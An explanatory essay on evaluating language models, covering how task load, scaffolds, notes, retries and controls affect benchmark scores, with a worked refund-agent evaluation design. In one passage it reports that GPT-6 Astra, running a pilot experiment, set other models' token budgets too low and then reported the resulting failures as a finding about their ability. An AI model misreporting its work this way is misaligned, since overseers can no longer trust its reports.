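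*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that the probability of a sentence depends on both its message and its grammaticality. A grammatical sentence can therefore be very improbable if it is about something strange. But if two sentences have the same message, the difference between their probabilities mostly reflects their grammar.

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The difference between the two methods, which they called the demand gap, tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for every ability except resisting a tempting answer. There were exceptions, such as the Pythia models, whose gap hardly changed with size on three of the four tests. These models were trained on far less data than the others.

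Training had a similar effect. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. The lower-demand methods gave better results early, and the higher-demand methods caught up later. A researcher who only asked the model which word comes next would have concluded that it learned to predict words much later than it did.

Guessing may explain part of the gap between writing and choosing, though. A model choosing at random between $3 and $1.50 would be right half the time, but one writing random prices would almost never write $1.50. The gap could therefore be large even in a model with no ability. Indeed, the small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but mostly wrote something else. The grammar test doesn't have this problem, because a guess is right half the time with either method.

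### Later models

Hu and Frank's models are now old and small, and newer ones don't always do better when researchers measure probabilities instead of asking the models directly. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on which word in a sentence should be emphasized. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. All the models gave the better sentence a higher probability more often than chance. Small models did worse when asked which sentence was better, as Hu and Frank would expect, but the three largest Gemma 4 models did much better when asked.

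Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words this way unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and the comparison is less reliable. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which a model is even less likely to write. Scores fell with both methods, but proportionally more when Pasternak compared probabilities. So measuring probabilities also places a demand on the model, which matters most when the test material is unlike what the model would normally write.

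In some other areas, asking a model still gives worse results than reading its probabilities. *CogBattery* (2026) compares how well 54 models and a group of people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, people's stated confidence scored 0.714 and the models' scored 0.573. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options did almost as well as people, at 0.705. An evaluator who relied on the models' stated confidence would have missed most of this information about which answers were right. Reading probabilities requires access to them, so Hu and Frank couldn't use this method on closed commercial models.

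### Raising the load on something the model can do

An evaluator can also vary the load and look for where the model begins to fail. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were right at least 94% of the time with chains of up to 128, but only 77.5% and 76.0% of the time with chains of 1,024. This suggests that they could apply the relations but became less reliable when they had to apply them many times.

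The test also used paired questions to check whether a model answered consistently. GPT-4.1 got both questions in a pair right 97.0% of the time at the shortest length and 56.8% at the longest. At the longest length, it got exactly one right in about a third of pairs, which looks more like slips or guessing than consistent use of a wrong rule.

This design can mislead if a model solves the short items with a shortcut that doesn't work on long ones. The model's success on short items would then not show that it has the ability being tested, and its failure on long ones would not be due to load.

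Evaluators can reduce doubt about whether a model has the ability by adding load only to items it solves without load, as Li and colleagues did with their batches of questions. Emura and Sugawara (2026) used a similar filter in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*. They gave models a second task by inserting sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", and then asked who had blended whom. They kept only sentence types the model understood at least 80% of the time without the sums.

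The sums made the sentence harder to read as well as giving the model more to do. Emura and Sugawara therefore added a version in which the model had to ignore the sums. For four of the seven models, accuracy on implausible sentences like this one fell even in that version, and having to solve the sums generally made no further difference. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, solving the sums lowered accuracy further on most types of sentence, although the last two stayed close to 100%. Without the extra version, doing two tasks at once would have seemed to hinder all seven models.

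Filtering can let in items that the model solved by luck, and it can also hide some of the effect of load. Emura and Sugawara discarded trials in which the model got the sum wrong, to make sure it had attempted both tasks. If a struggling model tends to fail at both tasks together, discarding those trials removes some of the cases where load did the most damage.

### Controls that give no help

A support adds text to the prompt, and that text may raise the score for reasons unrelated to load. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*. They divided image and video tasks into steps and tested 12 models on the later steps, giving them correct answers to the earlier steps, wrong answers, or no answers.

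On tasks that mainly required reasoning, correct answers raised average accuracy from 41% to 72%, eliminating more than half of the errors. The wrong answers also raised the scores of 10 of the 12 models on these tasks, so some of the gain may have come from seeing how the task divides into steps. Mistakes in earlier steps may therefore have caused fewer of the errors than the gain suggests.

Wrong answers can mislead a model, so they aren't a neutral control. They lowered every model's scores on perception and spatial judgement tasks. Listing the earlier questions without answers would better measure how much dividing a task into steps helps by itself.

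Hu and colleagues also found that an evaluator can't identify the main obstacle by testing each step separately. Giving models the answer to the single most useful step produced 84% of the gain from giving them the answers to all the steps, but that step was rarely the one they did worst on.

In other cases, a support may push the model towards one kind of answer, which helps only when that answer is right. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on stories like the one about Sally and Anne. Models did better on false beliefs when the last sentence said what a character "thinks" than when it said where the character goes to look. In matching stories where the character had seen the object move, and so had a true belief, the word "thinks" lowered scores.

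Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people often write "thinks" when a belief is wrong, so the word makes models more likely to name the place where the object isn't. An evaluator who used only false-belief stories would have mistaken this effect for better understanding.

### Errors and internal information

Two models with the same score can fail in different ways. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) separates wrong answers from responses that reached the output limit without a final answer. These unfinished responses made up 49 of 450 mathematics responses from three Qwen models and 5 of 300 from two DeepSeek models. They would count as wrong in a single accuracy figure, although a higher limit might have led to correct answers.

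The wrong answers can also show which task the model was doing, as they did in Hu and Lewis's n-back experiment. But different causes can produce the same error. A model that approves the $62 taxi ride may have misunderstood the receipt rule or matched the ride with another claim's receipt. The *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) assigns each failed attempt to exactly one of five failure modes. This makes failures easy to count but can't represent an attempt that failed for two reasons. The model's written reasoning may not show the cause either, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

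Millière and Rathkopf argue that looking inside the model is the most direct way to tell whether something other than the tested ability is lowering performance. They describe an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. In one test question, someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars had to get larger jars, and the model had to say what was too big. It preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The text was the same each time, so the first failure must have come from too little processing.

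Interference is another possible cause of failure. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which a small network trained to do a type of addition had learned a general method but still made mistakes because memorised answers interfered with it. A behavioural test would show only that the network got new sums wrong.

Probes like those Gong used on the n-back task may find information that the model doesn't use, or detect something other than what the researcher is looking for. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) points out that a probe for grammar might instead be detecting how probable a sentence is. If so, its success wouldn't show that the model distinguishes grammatical sentences from probable ones.

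### Who should gain from support?

Schools face a similar problem when they give some students accommodations, such as extra time or having an exam read aloud, which are meant to remove obstacles unrelated to the subject of the test. *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, by Sireci, Li and Scarpati, gives the example of a student whose first language is Spanish and who does worse on a maths test in English than she would in Spanish.

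According to the interaction hypothesis, a fair accommodation raises the scores of students who need it but not those of other students. Researchers can check whether an accommodation is fair by testing both groups with and without it. If both groups gain equally, the accommodation may simply make the test easier.

The evidence on people better fits a weaker version, in which students who need an accommodation should gain more from it than other students. Sireci and colleagues proposed this version, which other researchers call a differential boost, because students without disabilities also gained in many of the 38 studies they found with usable data, especially from extra time. *A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Vanchu-Orosco, 2012) combined 34 studies and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations for students with disabilities and 0.17 for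 others.

This pattern doesn't always hold. Cuff, Keys and colleagues (2025), in *Extra time in assessments*, reviewed 37 studies for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. In some of them, students without disabilities gained more from extra time than students with disabilities, sometimes because the test was still rushed even with it. In other cases, they may have gained more because they knew the material, since extra time can't make up for missing knowledge.

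A differential boost doesn't prove an accommodation is fair. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) describes a hypothetical spelling test in which students may ask for a dictionary. Suppose the dictionary raises the scores of students who are still learning English but not those of native speakers, perhaps because native speakers were already near the maximum score. The boost would match the prediction, but the test would no longer measure spelling.

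The Council therefore recommends comparing scores with separate evidence of the ability. Researchers did this for students with learning disabilities who had extra time on the SAT, a US college admissions test. The students' college grades were lower than their SAT scores predicted, and the gap grew with the amount of extra time. Their high school grades predicted their college grades well, so the extra time had probably inflated their SAT scores.

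Hu and Frank's results resemble a differential boost, with small models in the place of the students who need help. The analogy is limited because evaluators have no independent diagnosis for a model, as a school does when it identifies slow readers with a separate reading test. If evaluators conclude that load hinders a model from the fact that support raised its score, they can't then use the same rise as evidence that the support helps models hindered by load. There may also be no unaffected group. If a list of 500 items is too long for every model, a shorter list could raise all their scores and still be a fair form of support.

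Evaluators can give a model the same questions with and without support, in fresh conversations so that the first attempt can't affect the second. This comparison is harder for schools, because practice and fatigue can distort a student's second score.

### Comparing the gains

To compare gains between models that start from different scores, we can use a simple formula:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty − sensitivity × load

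The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Ability belongs to the model and difficulty to the items. Sensitivity is how much each unit of load hurts the model. If support changes only the load, ability and difficulty cancel out when we subtract one score from the other:

gain in log-odds = sensitivity × reduction in load

Suppose two models check the same expense claims, first in a long list and then in a list with support, such as a reminder of the rule before each claim. The numbers are invented.

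| | Without support | With support | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48% | 88% | 40 | 2.07 |
| Model B | 20% | 25% | 5 | 0.29 |

If the support reduced the load equally for both models, model A is about seven times as sensitive to load as model B. Most of A's failures disappear with support, while B still fails on three quarters of the claims. We would expect this if A can apply the rule and B can't.

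The evaluator then runs a control on model A, replacing each reminder with a sentence of the same length that is unrelated to the rule. A scores 61%. The control's gain is 0.53, which leaves about 1.55 of the total gain of 2.07 for the content of the reminder (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). About a quarter of the gain therefore came from something other than the content. Perhaps the extra sentences separated the claims and made it easier for the model to keep its place. That would still reduce load, but it wouldn't show that the model had been forgetting the rule.

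These estimates need a lot of data. With 100 independent claims in each condition, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.72 for A's total gain, ±0.67 for B's and ±0.56 for the control's, so only A's total gain is clearly above zero.

The formula also can't separate low ability from load that the support didn't remove. B would get the same scores if it knew the rule well but struggled with something the reminders didn't make easier, such as matching claims with receipts. Testing several list lengths, down to a single claim, would help distinguish these cases.

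### Floors, ceilings and support that doesn't work

The same gain in log-odds produces different gains in percentage points depending on a model's starting score. A gain of 1 takes a model from 50% to 73%, but only from 2% to 5% or from 95% to 98%. Near the bottom of the scale, a test may be so hard that even a useful support hardly changes the score (a floor effect). Near the top, a model has almost no room to improve (a ceiling effect). Log-odds allow for this, but they can't be used for a score of exactly 0% or 100% because they are infinite there.

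On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score from guessing. Suppose a model's score on yes-or-no questions rises from 55% to 60%, a gain of 0.20 in log-odds. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it knew 10% of the answers before and 20% after. The log-odds gain between those two figures is 0.81, about four times as large.

Performance may also fail to improve because the support removed the wrong obstacle, or only one of several, as happened when Setoh and colleagues made only one of their two changes to the false-belief test. A support can also add a demand, as the shuffled alphabet did for models that couldn't use it well.

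Sometimes the test-taker doesn't use the support. Michigan State University's *Do students use extended-time testing accommodations?* (2023) reports that nearly 60% of students with disabilities were eligible for extra time on a national test, but fewer than 29% used it. In *Extended Time Accommodation and the Academic, Behavioral, and Psychological Outcomes* (2023), students with learning disabilities who used their extra time scored higher than those without it, while those who had it but didn't use it scored lower. Evaluators can check a model's record for the same problem, for example by checking whether it opened the notes it was allowed to consult.

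The case for missing competence is stronger if several different kinds of support fail and the same kinds work for other models. Failure on a single version of a task is weak evidence. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a test in which models must say what one character believes about another character's false belief. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without instruction training scored 9%, where guessing would give 50%, because it kept naming an object's true colour instead of the colour the character had in mind. Models of this type failed the plain version at every size up to 32 billion parameters, but the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models could reach the maximum score with a more explicit prompt.

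## When does support make a model look more capable than it is?

When support raises a score, the model may have had the ability all along, or the support may have supplied it. Suppose a model misjudges half of a list of expense claims, then gets a tool that compares each amount with $50, checks for a receipt and returns a verdict. The model only has to copy the verdict, so it scores 100%, but so would any other model that can call the tool, including one that could never apply the expense rule itself.

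Child psychologists argued about a similar problem in the 1990s. Infants can't answer questions, so researchers often measured how long they looked at things. If a baby looked longer at an impossible event than at an ordinary one, some researchers concluded that the baby knew the event was impossible, but the baby might only have noticed something new. In *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition*, the published version of his side of a 1997 debate, Haith (1998) called the prevailing view of infants' behaviour "much too rich" and asked how much of the cognition was in the infant's head and how much was in the theorist's mind. Spelke (1998), on the other side of the debate, argued that researchers now had tools for studying the minds of children who can't yet speak.

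Babies can take tests that only require looking because these tests demand very little. But the less a test-taker has to do, the more ways there are to succeed without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Adding support to a model's test has the same effect.

### Plans, notes and training

A scaffold can do the planning for a model, as it did for the one that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists an extreme case from April 2026, a scaffold described as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". It scored 95.3% on the public games, while leading models without such help scored under 1% on the semi-private ones. OpenClaw, a general scaffold that gave the model memory and let it run code, scored 5.2% in May. The 95.3% mostly reflects what people worked out about the games before the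 model played them.

Support can make a model look more capable than it is by giving it the answer. Agno, a company whose customers build AI agents, gave Gemini 3.7 Flash notes that the stronger GPT-5.6 had written about the ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini scored 37.33 without the notes and 96.42 with them, while writing a third as many tokens. The notes presumably explain how the games work, which is what the benchmark requires players to discover. The result is useful to a company that wants to run a cheap model on familiar work, which is how Agno presents it. It doesn't show that Gemini 3.7 Flash can learn a new game almost perfectly, which would have to be tested on games that GPT-5.6 had never played.

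Training can also teach a model the task. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers came first in a competition on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles, with a score of 24.03%. Their model had only 4 billion parameters, but they had given it extra training for the competition, and NVIDIA reports that it outperformed far larger models. The score is good evidence of what the model can do after that training, but weak evidence of what it could do before or how it would handle a different kind of puzzle.

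Training can raise a model's score without teaching it a new ability. If a model can solve a problem but writes its answer in the wrong format, training on a few examples may fix the format, and the higher score then reflects something the model could already do. This explanation is less plausible if the model needs a lot of training or the training material closely resembles the test.

### A hundred tries

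Feedback can turn guessing into a search. On a yes-or-no question, a model that learns its first answer was wrong only has to give the other one. Harder questions take more tries, but the effect can be just as large. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A program that picks at random from 50 possible answers also has a 2% chance per try, so a model with no ability at all could score about 87% after 100 tries.

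The same model's score depends on how well its answers are checked. The 87% figure assumes a checker that recognises the right answer when it appears. If nobody can check the answers and the evaluator picks one of the 100 at random, it will be right 2% of the time. If a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept an average of 2 right answers and 4.9 wrong ones out of 100, so the first answer it accepts will be right only about 29% of the time.

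In practice, the chance of success also varies from task to task, so extra tries help less than the formula predicts. Briefly's *AI agents failed at real-world consulting tasks* summarises a test in which Mercor, an AI training company, gave leading models consulting, banking and legal tasks. The agents completed less than 25% of the tasks on the first try and 40% with eight tries. If every task had a 25% chance of success on each try, they would have completed 90% with eight tries. It seems the agents could do some of the tasks fairly often and others almost never.

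The source of the feedback also matters. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few solved examples, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the main development of that year as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle in response to feedback. Such a system can test its program on the solved examples, and because every test-taker has those examples, this is part of solving the puzzle. But telling a model whether its final answer is correct, which raised scores so much on Humanity's Last Exam, gives it information that the question doesn't contain.

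In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best refinement system, built by Poetiq on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54%. The best commercial model without such a system, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. The refinement system cost $30 per puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5. Because the two results come from different models, they don't show how much the refinement loop added.

### Who deserves the credit

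An evaluator can put a weaker model in the same scaffold to see how much the original model contributes. A weaker model using the tool that judges expense claims would also score 100%, which would show that the score comes from the tool. If the weaker model fails, the stronger one must be contributing something, although this may only be skill at operating the scaffold.

It isn't always clear how much of a score is due to the model and how much to its scaffold. ShellBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests agents in several scaffolds on everyday tasks with emails, calendars and receipts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of scaffold, but the scaffold made more difference for stronger models. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a scaffold called Pi and 38.1% in Claude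 Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi and lost to it in Claude Code, so we can't say which is better at these tasks without naming a scaffold.

Evaluators can also remove parts of a scaffold one at a time, a method called ablation. If the score stays the same, the model didn't need that part, at least while it had the others. But two parts may do the same job. If a model has both a notes file and an automatic summary, removing either one may not change the score, while removing both lowers it sharply. An evaluator who removed only one part at a time would wrongly conclude that memory support didn't matter.

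A third test is to move the scaffold to new tasks. A scaffold that contains solutions to particular tasks won't help much on tasks its builders never saw. For example, the Duke University scaffold raised a model's score to 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game but left it at zero on another.

The Duck, a system that seems to do well by these standards, won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, for open-source entries submitted by the end of June. ARC Prize describes it as a scaffold from Tufa Labs around Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough for the team to run locally. The model receives the board as an image and as text, writes and runs Python code, takes an action and checks the result. The software drops the oldest messages to keep the conversation within the context window.

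The games in the competition are hidden, so Tufa Labs couldn't build solutions to them into its scaffold. It says its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images, and that hand-crafted tools made the model worse. Similarly, the third-placed entry included software to generate several possible moves and choose between them, but its best run had all of that software switched off. The second-placed team made each feature easy to switch off so that it could measure its contribution.

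It is less clear how much The Duck's success depended on writing code. The other two entries chose their moves without writing code, but they also used a different model, Gemma 4 31B, and a different way of keeping notes. ARC Prize's announcement ranks the three entries without giving their scores, so it doesn't show how large The Duck's lead was.

### When load is part of the job

Support can make a model look more useful than it is even when it doesn't reveal any answers. Suppose a company wants an agent to manage a project for three months. The agent will have to remember decisions, notice when documents contradict each other and keep track of unfinished work. A three-month project is a fair test of whether it can do this. An evaluator who splits the project into separate questions removes much of what the company wants to measure. Models often do worse when they have several tasks at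 once, so the result will probably be too optimistic.

Tests of professional work differ in how much of this load they include. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, puts the information a model needs in the prompt. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human experts on it. Models seemed to do worse in occupations where people slowly build connections or work out what a client really wants.

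GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, requires models to find the information they need themselves. In its finance test, they search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model at launch scored 12% overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects that would take weeks, also spreads the information over thousands of messages, transcripts and other files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the best results but met every grading criterion on only 3% of tasks.

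We can't attribute the difference between GDPval and these later tests to the search for information alone. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. Under30CEO reports that safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity. AA-Briefcase's 3% is low partly because a model fails a task if it misses a single criterion. A cleaner test would give models the same GDPx tasks twice, once with all the files and once with only the relevant ones.

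In the first round of tests on its own work, in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by hand against the standards it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% meant that it could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it.

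The November round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index.

These results are good evidence that benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is, but they don't show that load is the reason. In October, the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still designed a graph with far too much information. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, mistaking the effect of a task demand for a lack of competence.

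The zero pass rate also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If evaluators drop each task once models can do it, the remaining tasks will always make models look unable to do the job.

More broadly, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, that benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of the tasks AI can complete in real research. One suggested cause is that evaluators favour tasks a program can mark, which tend to be tidier than real work. If so, longer benchmark tasks wouldn't fix the problem unless they were also messier.

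### What a determined user could get

Whether the model or its support deserves the credit matters much less when the question is what someone could achieve with the model's help. A person who wants to break into a computer network can choose the best scaffold, keep complete notes, run the model a hundred times and see whether each attempt worked. If the model succeeds on 2% of independent tries, this person has an 87% chance of getting in at least once in a hundred tries, so an evaluator who reports only the 2% badly understates the danger.

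This argument applies only to support that the user could get. Someone attacking a network has no answer key, and someone with access to a stronger model's notes may be able to use the stronger model instead. Failed tries can also reduce the chance of success. If each failed try has a 1% chance of alerting the network's owners, who then shut the attacker out, the chance of getting in within 100 tries falls from 87% to about 64%.

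However, a determined user may find better support than the evaluator did, so a poor result with one scaffold doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can do. For example, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents still struggle with open-ended research, but calls its findings tentative and mentions plans to test newer models and possibly improve the scaffold.

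### Three claims about a model

People who disagree about supported scores are often making different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Score that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model can do the task unaided | Success on a single try without support |
| The model can do the task with stated support | Success on new tasks with that support, including the same number of tries and the same checker |
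| The model will do the task reliably in use | How often it succeeds every time, in the conditions and to the standard of the real work |

A model that succeeds on 80% of independent tries has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. The 99.97% is the relevant figure for a user who can recognise a good answer and has time to wait for one, while the 33% is the relevant figure for a company that acts on every answer without checking it.

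Some developers and evaluators now report how often a model succeeds on every one of several tries at the same task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra on a test of finding and using the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five tries. Its accuracy on a single try must be roughly between 62.5%, if it always got the same questions right and always missed the others, and 91%, if every question were equally hard for it. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of any model but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

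Reliability also depends on what counts as success. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects and counts only work that human judges consider at least as good as a paid professional's. UA.News reports that about 10% of the ShellBench attempts that produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. In one case, agents failed 79.5% of the time to account for someone having to pick up a child from school.

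A reliability test can include support that the model will also have when people use it. If a company's software will number the expense claims and repeat the receipt rule before each one, the test should do the same. But if employees will paste in their claims in any order and without the rule, a high score on a test with that support doesn't show that the company can rely on the model.

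## How should a supported evaluation be designed and reported?

A supported score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports what the support did and how the model scored without it. The following procedure provides that information:

1. State the ability you want to measure and the claim you want to make, because these determine what counts as support and what counts as part of the task.
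2. List everything else the test requires, since any of it could cause a failure.
3. Read failed attempts to find out which of these demands cause trouble.
4. Choose supports that target those demands. Other help adds cost and may give away answers.
5. Develop the supports on separate tasks, because a support adjusted to fit the test may not work on anything else.
6. Run the test without support, with support and with a control, to see how much of any gain comes from the support's content.
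7. Raise the token budget until the score levels off, or report that it was still rising. Otherwise a small budget may look like a lack of ability.
8. Report every condition with its cost, so that readers can find the score that answers their own question.

Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to decide refund requests under a policy with 60 rules. In the ordinary test, the agent gets the whole policy and a list of 20 cases. It can look up orders, and for each case it must approve the refund, refuse it or pass the case to a manager. It decides 61% of cases correctly. The numbers in this example are invented.

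### The claim and the other demands

The ability being tested is reaching the decision that the policy requires. The retailer is willing to build software around the agent, so it claims that the agent can do this with stated support. If the retailer planned to paste in lists of 20 cases instead, only the ordinary test would be relevant to its claim.

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), evaluators should define what they are measuring before they run anything, and should measure its components separately. In the refund example, the two main components are finding the rules that apply to a case and applying them. If the agent can't find the right rules, a better search tool may help. If it misapplies a rule it already has, the retailer probably needs a different model.

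The retailer then lists the other demands, along with possible supports and their risks.

| Demand | Possible support | What the support might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping 20 cases apart | One case per call | Nothing |
| Finding the right rules among 60 | Repeat those rules beside the case | Which rules apply, and sometimes the decision |
| Remembering earlier decisions | A running record of decisions | Earlier answers, if the evaluator fills it in |

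The record is necessary because some rules depend on earlier cases. For example, the policy allows each customer only one goodwill refund a month. An agent that sees one case per call can't apply this rule unless it is shown its earlier decisions. The record should contain the agent's own decisions, including the wrong ones, because in real use nobody would correct them first.

### Reading the failures

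The retailer reads 50 wrong decisions from practice lists. In 24 of them, the agent used details from another case. It overlooked a rule in 13, ignored an earlier decision in 5 and misapplied a rule it had quoted correctly in 8. The 24 mix-ups between cases suggest trying one case per call first, but this is only a hypothesis because different causes can produce the same error.

METR's (2024) guidelines sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. Spurious failures, such as those caused by a scaffold bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. When spurious failures come from a model's habits, METR expects that an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct them. Real failures have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks but may cause problems on others. For example, an agent that checks every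 step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

METR's 2024 list of real failures includes difficulty using information from earlier in the context and trouble with long tasks where the model can't compress everything it has learned into the available space. Both may come from task load, and later experiments on ARC-AGI-3 greatly reduced such problems by preserving more of the model's earlier work. An evaluator who follows the list too closely could therefore mistake a fixable memory problem for a limit of the model. However, METR also tells evaluators to try to fix real failures on practice tasks, and it describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tested.

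### Developing supports on separate cases

Suppose the retailer tries 30 wordings of its instructions on 400 final test cases and keeps the best one. If the agent's true accuracy is 80% with every wording, chance will typically move each score by about 2 points. If the scores vary independently, the best score will be about 4 points above the true accuracy.

To avoid this, the International Network recommends three sets of items with no overlap:

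- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set with 70% to 80% of the items, for adjusting prompts and settings
- an evaluation set with the remaining 20% to 30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the adjustments are finished

The percentages are a rule of thumb, since the number of items in each set matters more. A retailer with 80 old lists of 20 cases each could use 4 lists for exploration, 56 for tuning and 20 for evaluation. It should keep each list whole, because a decision can depend on an earlier case in the same list.

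METR also separates practice tasks from test tasks, and treats a much higher score on the practice tasks as a possible sign of overfitting. But if a spurious failure first appears on the test tasks, evaluators can fix the problem and run the task again, or even count the attempt as a success. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that this can overstate what a model can do if evaluators wrongly classify some failures as spurious. Reporting the score before and after these corrections would show readers how much it depends on that judgement.

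### Running the conditions

The retailer runs four versions of the test on the 20 evaluation lists:

- Ordinary list: the original test
- Single cases: one case per call, with the whole policy and the agent's running record
- Relevant rules: the same as single cases, with the rules that apply repeated beside the case
- Other rules: the same as single cases, but with an equally long extract of rules that don't apply

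The last version is the control. Both extracts should have the same neutral heading, such as "Extract from the policy", so that the agent doesn't assume every rule in the extract applies. Irrelevant rules could still mislead the agent and lower its score, which would make the relevant rules look more helpful than they are. The retailer should therefore also compare the control with the single cases.

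These are some of the patterns it might find:

| Ordinary list | Single cases | Relevant rules | Other rules | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 86% | 88% | 86% | The list caused most of the failures |
| 61% | 64% | 87% | 65% | The agent can apply the rules but often doesn't find them |
| 61% | 64% | 87% | 85% | Having an extract helps, whatever it contains |
| 61% | 63% | 65% | 63% | The agent can't apply the rules, or something else is in the way |
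| 61% | 52% | 54% | 52% | The new format causes problems of its own |

The first pattern gives the retailer good evidence for its claim, provided that its software will present the cases in the same way. The second pattern would support the claim only if the software can find the right rules without an employee's help. If the retailer wants the agent to search the policy itself, the agent hasn't yet shown that it can do the job.

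In the third pattern, the agent may be checking the policy more carefully because an extract prompts it to. If so, a short instruction to check the policy might work just as well. In the fourth, the retailer should test the agent on easier cases that involve a single rule. If the agent still consistently misapplies the rule, it probably lacks the ability. In the fifth, the running record could easily be the cause, because one wrong entry can affect several later decisions. The retailer could test this by filling in the record with correct decisions, but should use that version only for diagnosis, because it would give away information.

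If giving the agent only the relevant rules raises its score, the retailer should check whether the choice of rules reveals the answer. For example, an agent shown only the rule "Final-sale items are never refundable" can guess that the request should be refused with hardly any need to read the case. The retailer can test for this by giving the agent the selected rules without the cases. If 45% of requests should be refused, an agent that always refuses will score 45%, so one that scores 70% without seeing the cases must be getting a lot of information from the choice of rules. To reduce this, the retailer could mix in similar rules that don't apply, or have the agent choose the rules itself in a separate call.

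### Finding out whether the score has levelled off

McFadyen and colleagues use a simple measure of how fast a score is still rising at the largest budget tested:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat growth below 1 point as weak, which means a gain of less than about 0.3 points from the last doubling of tokens.

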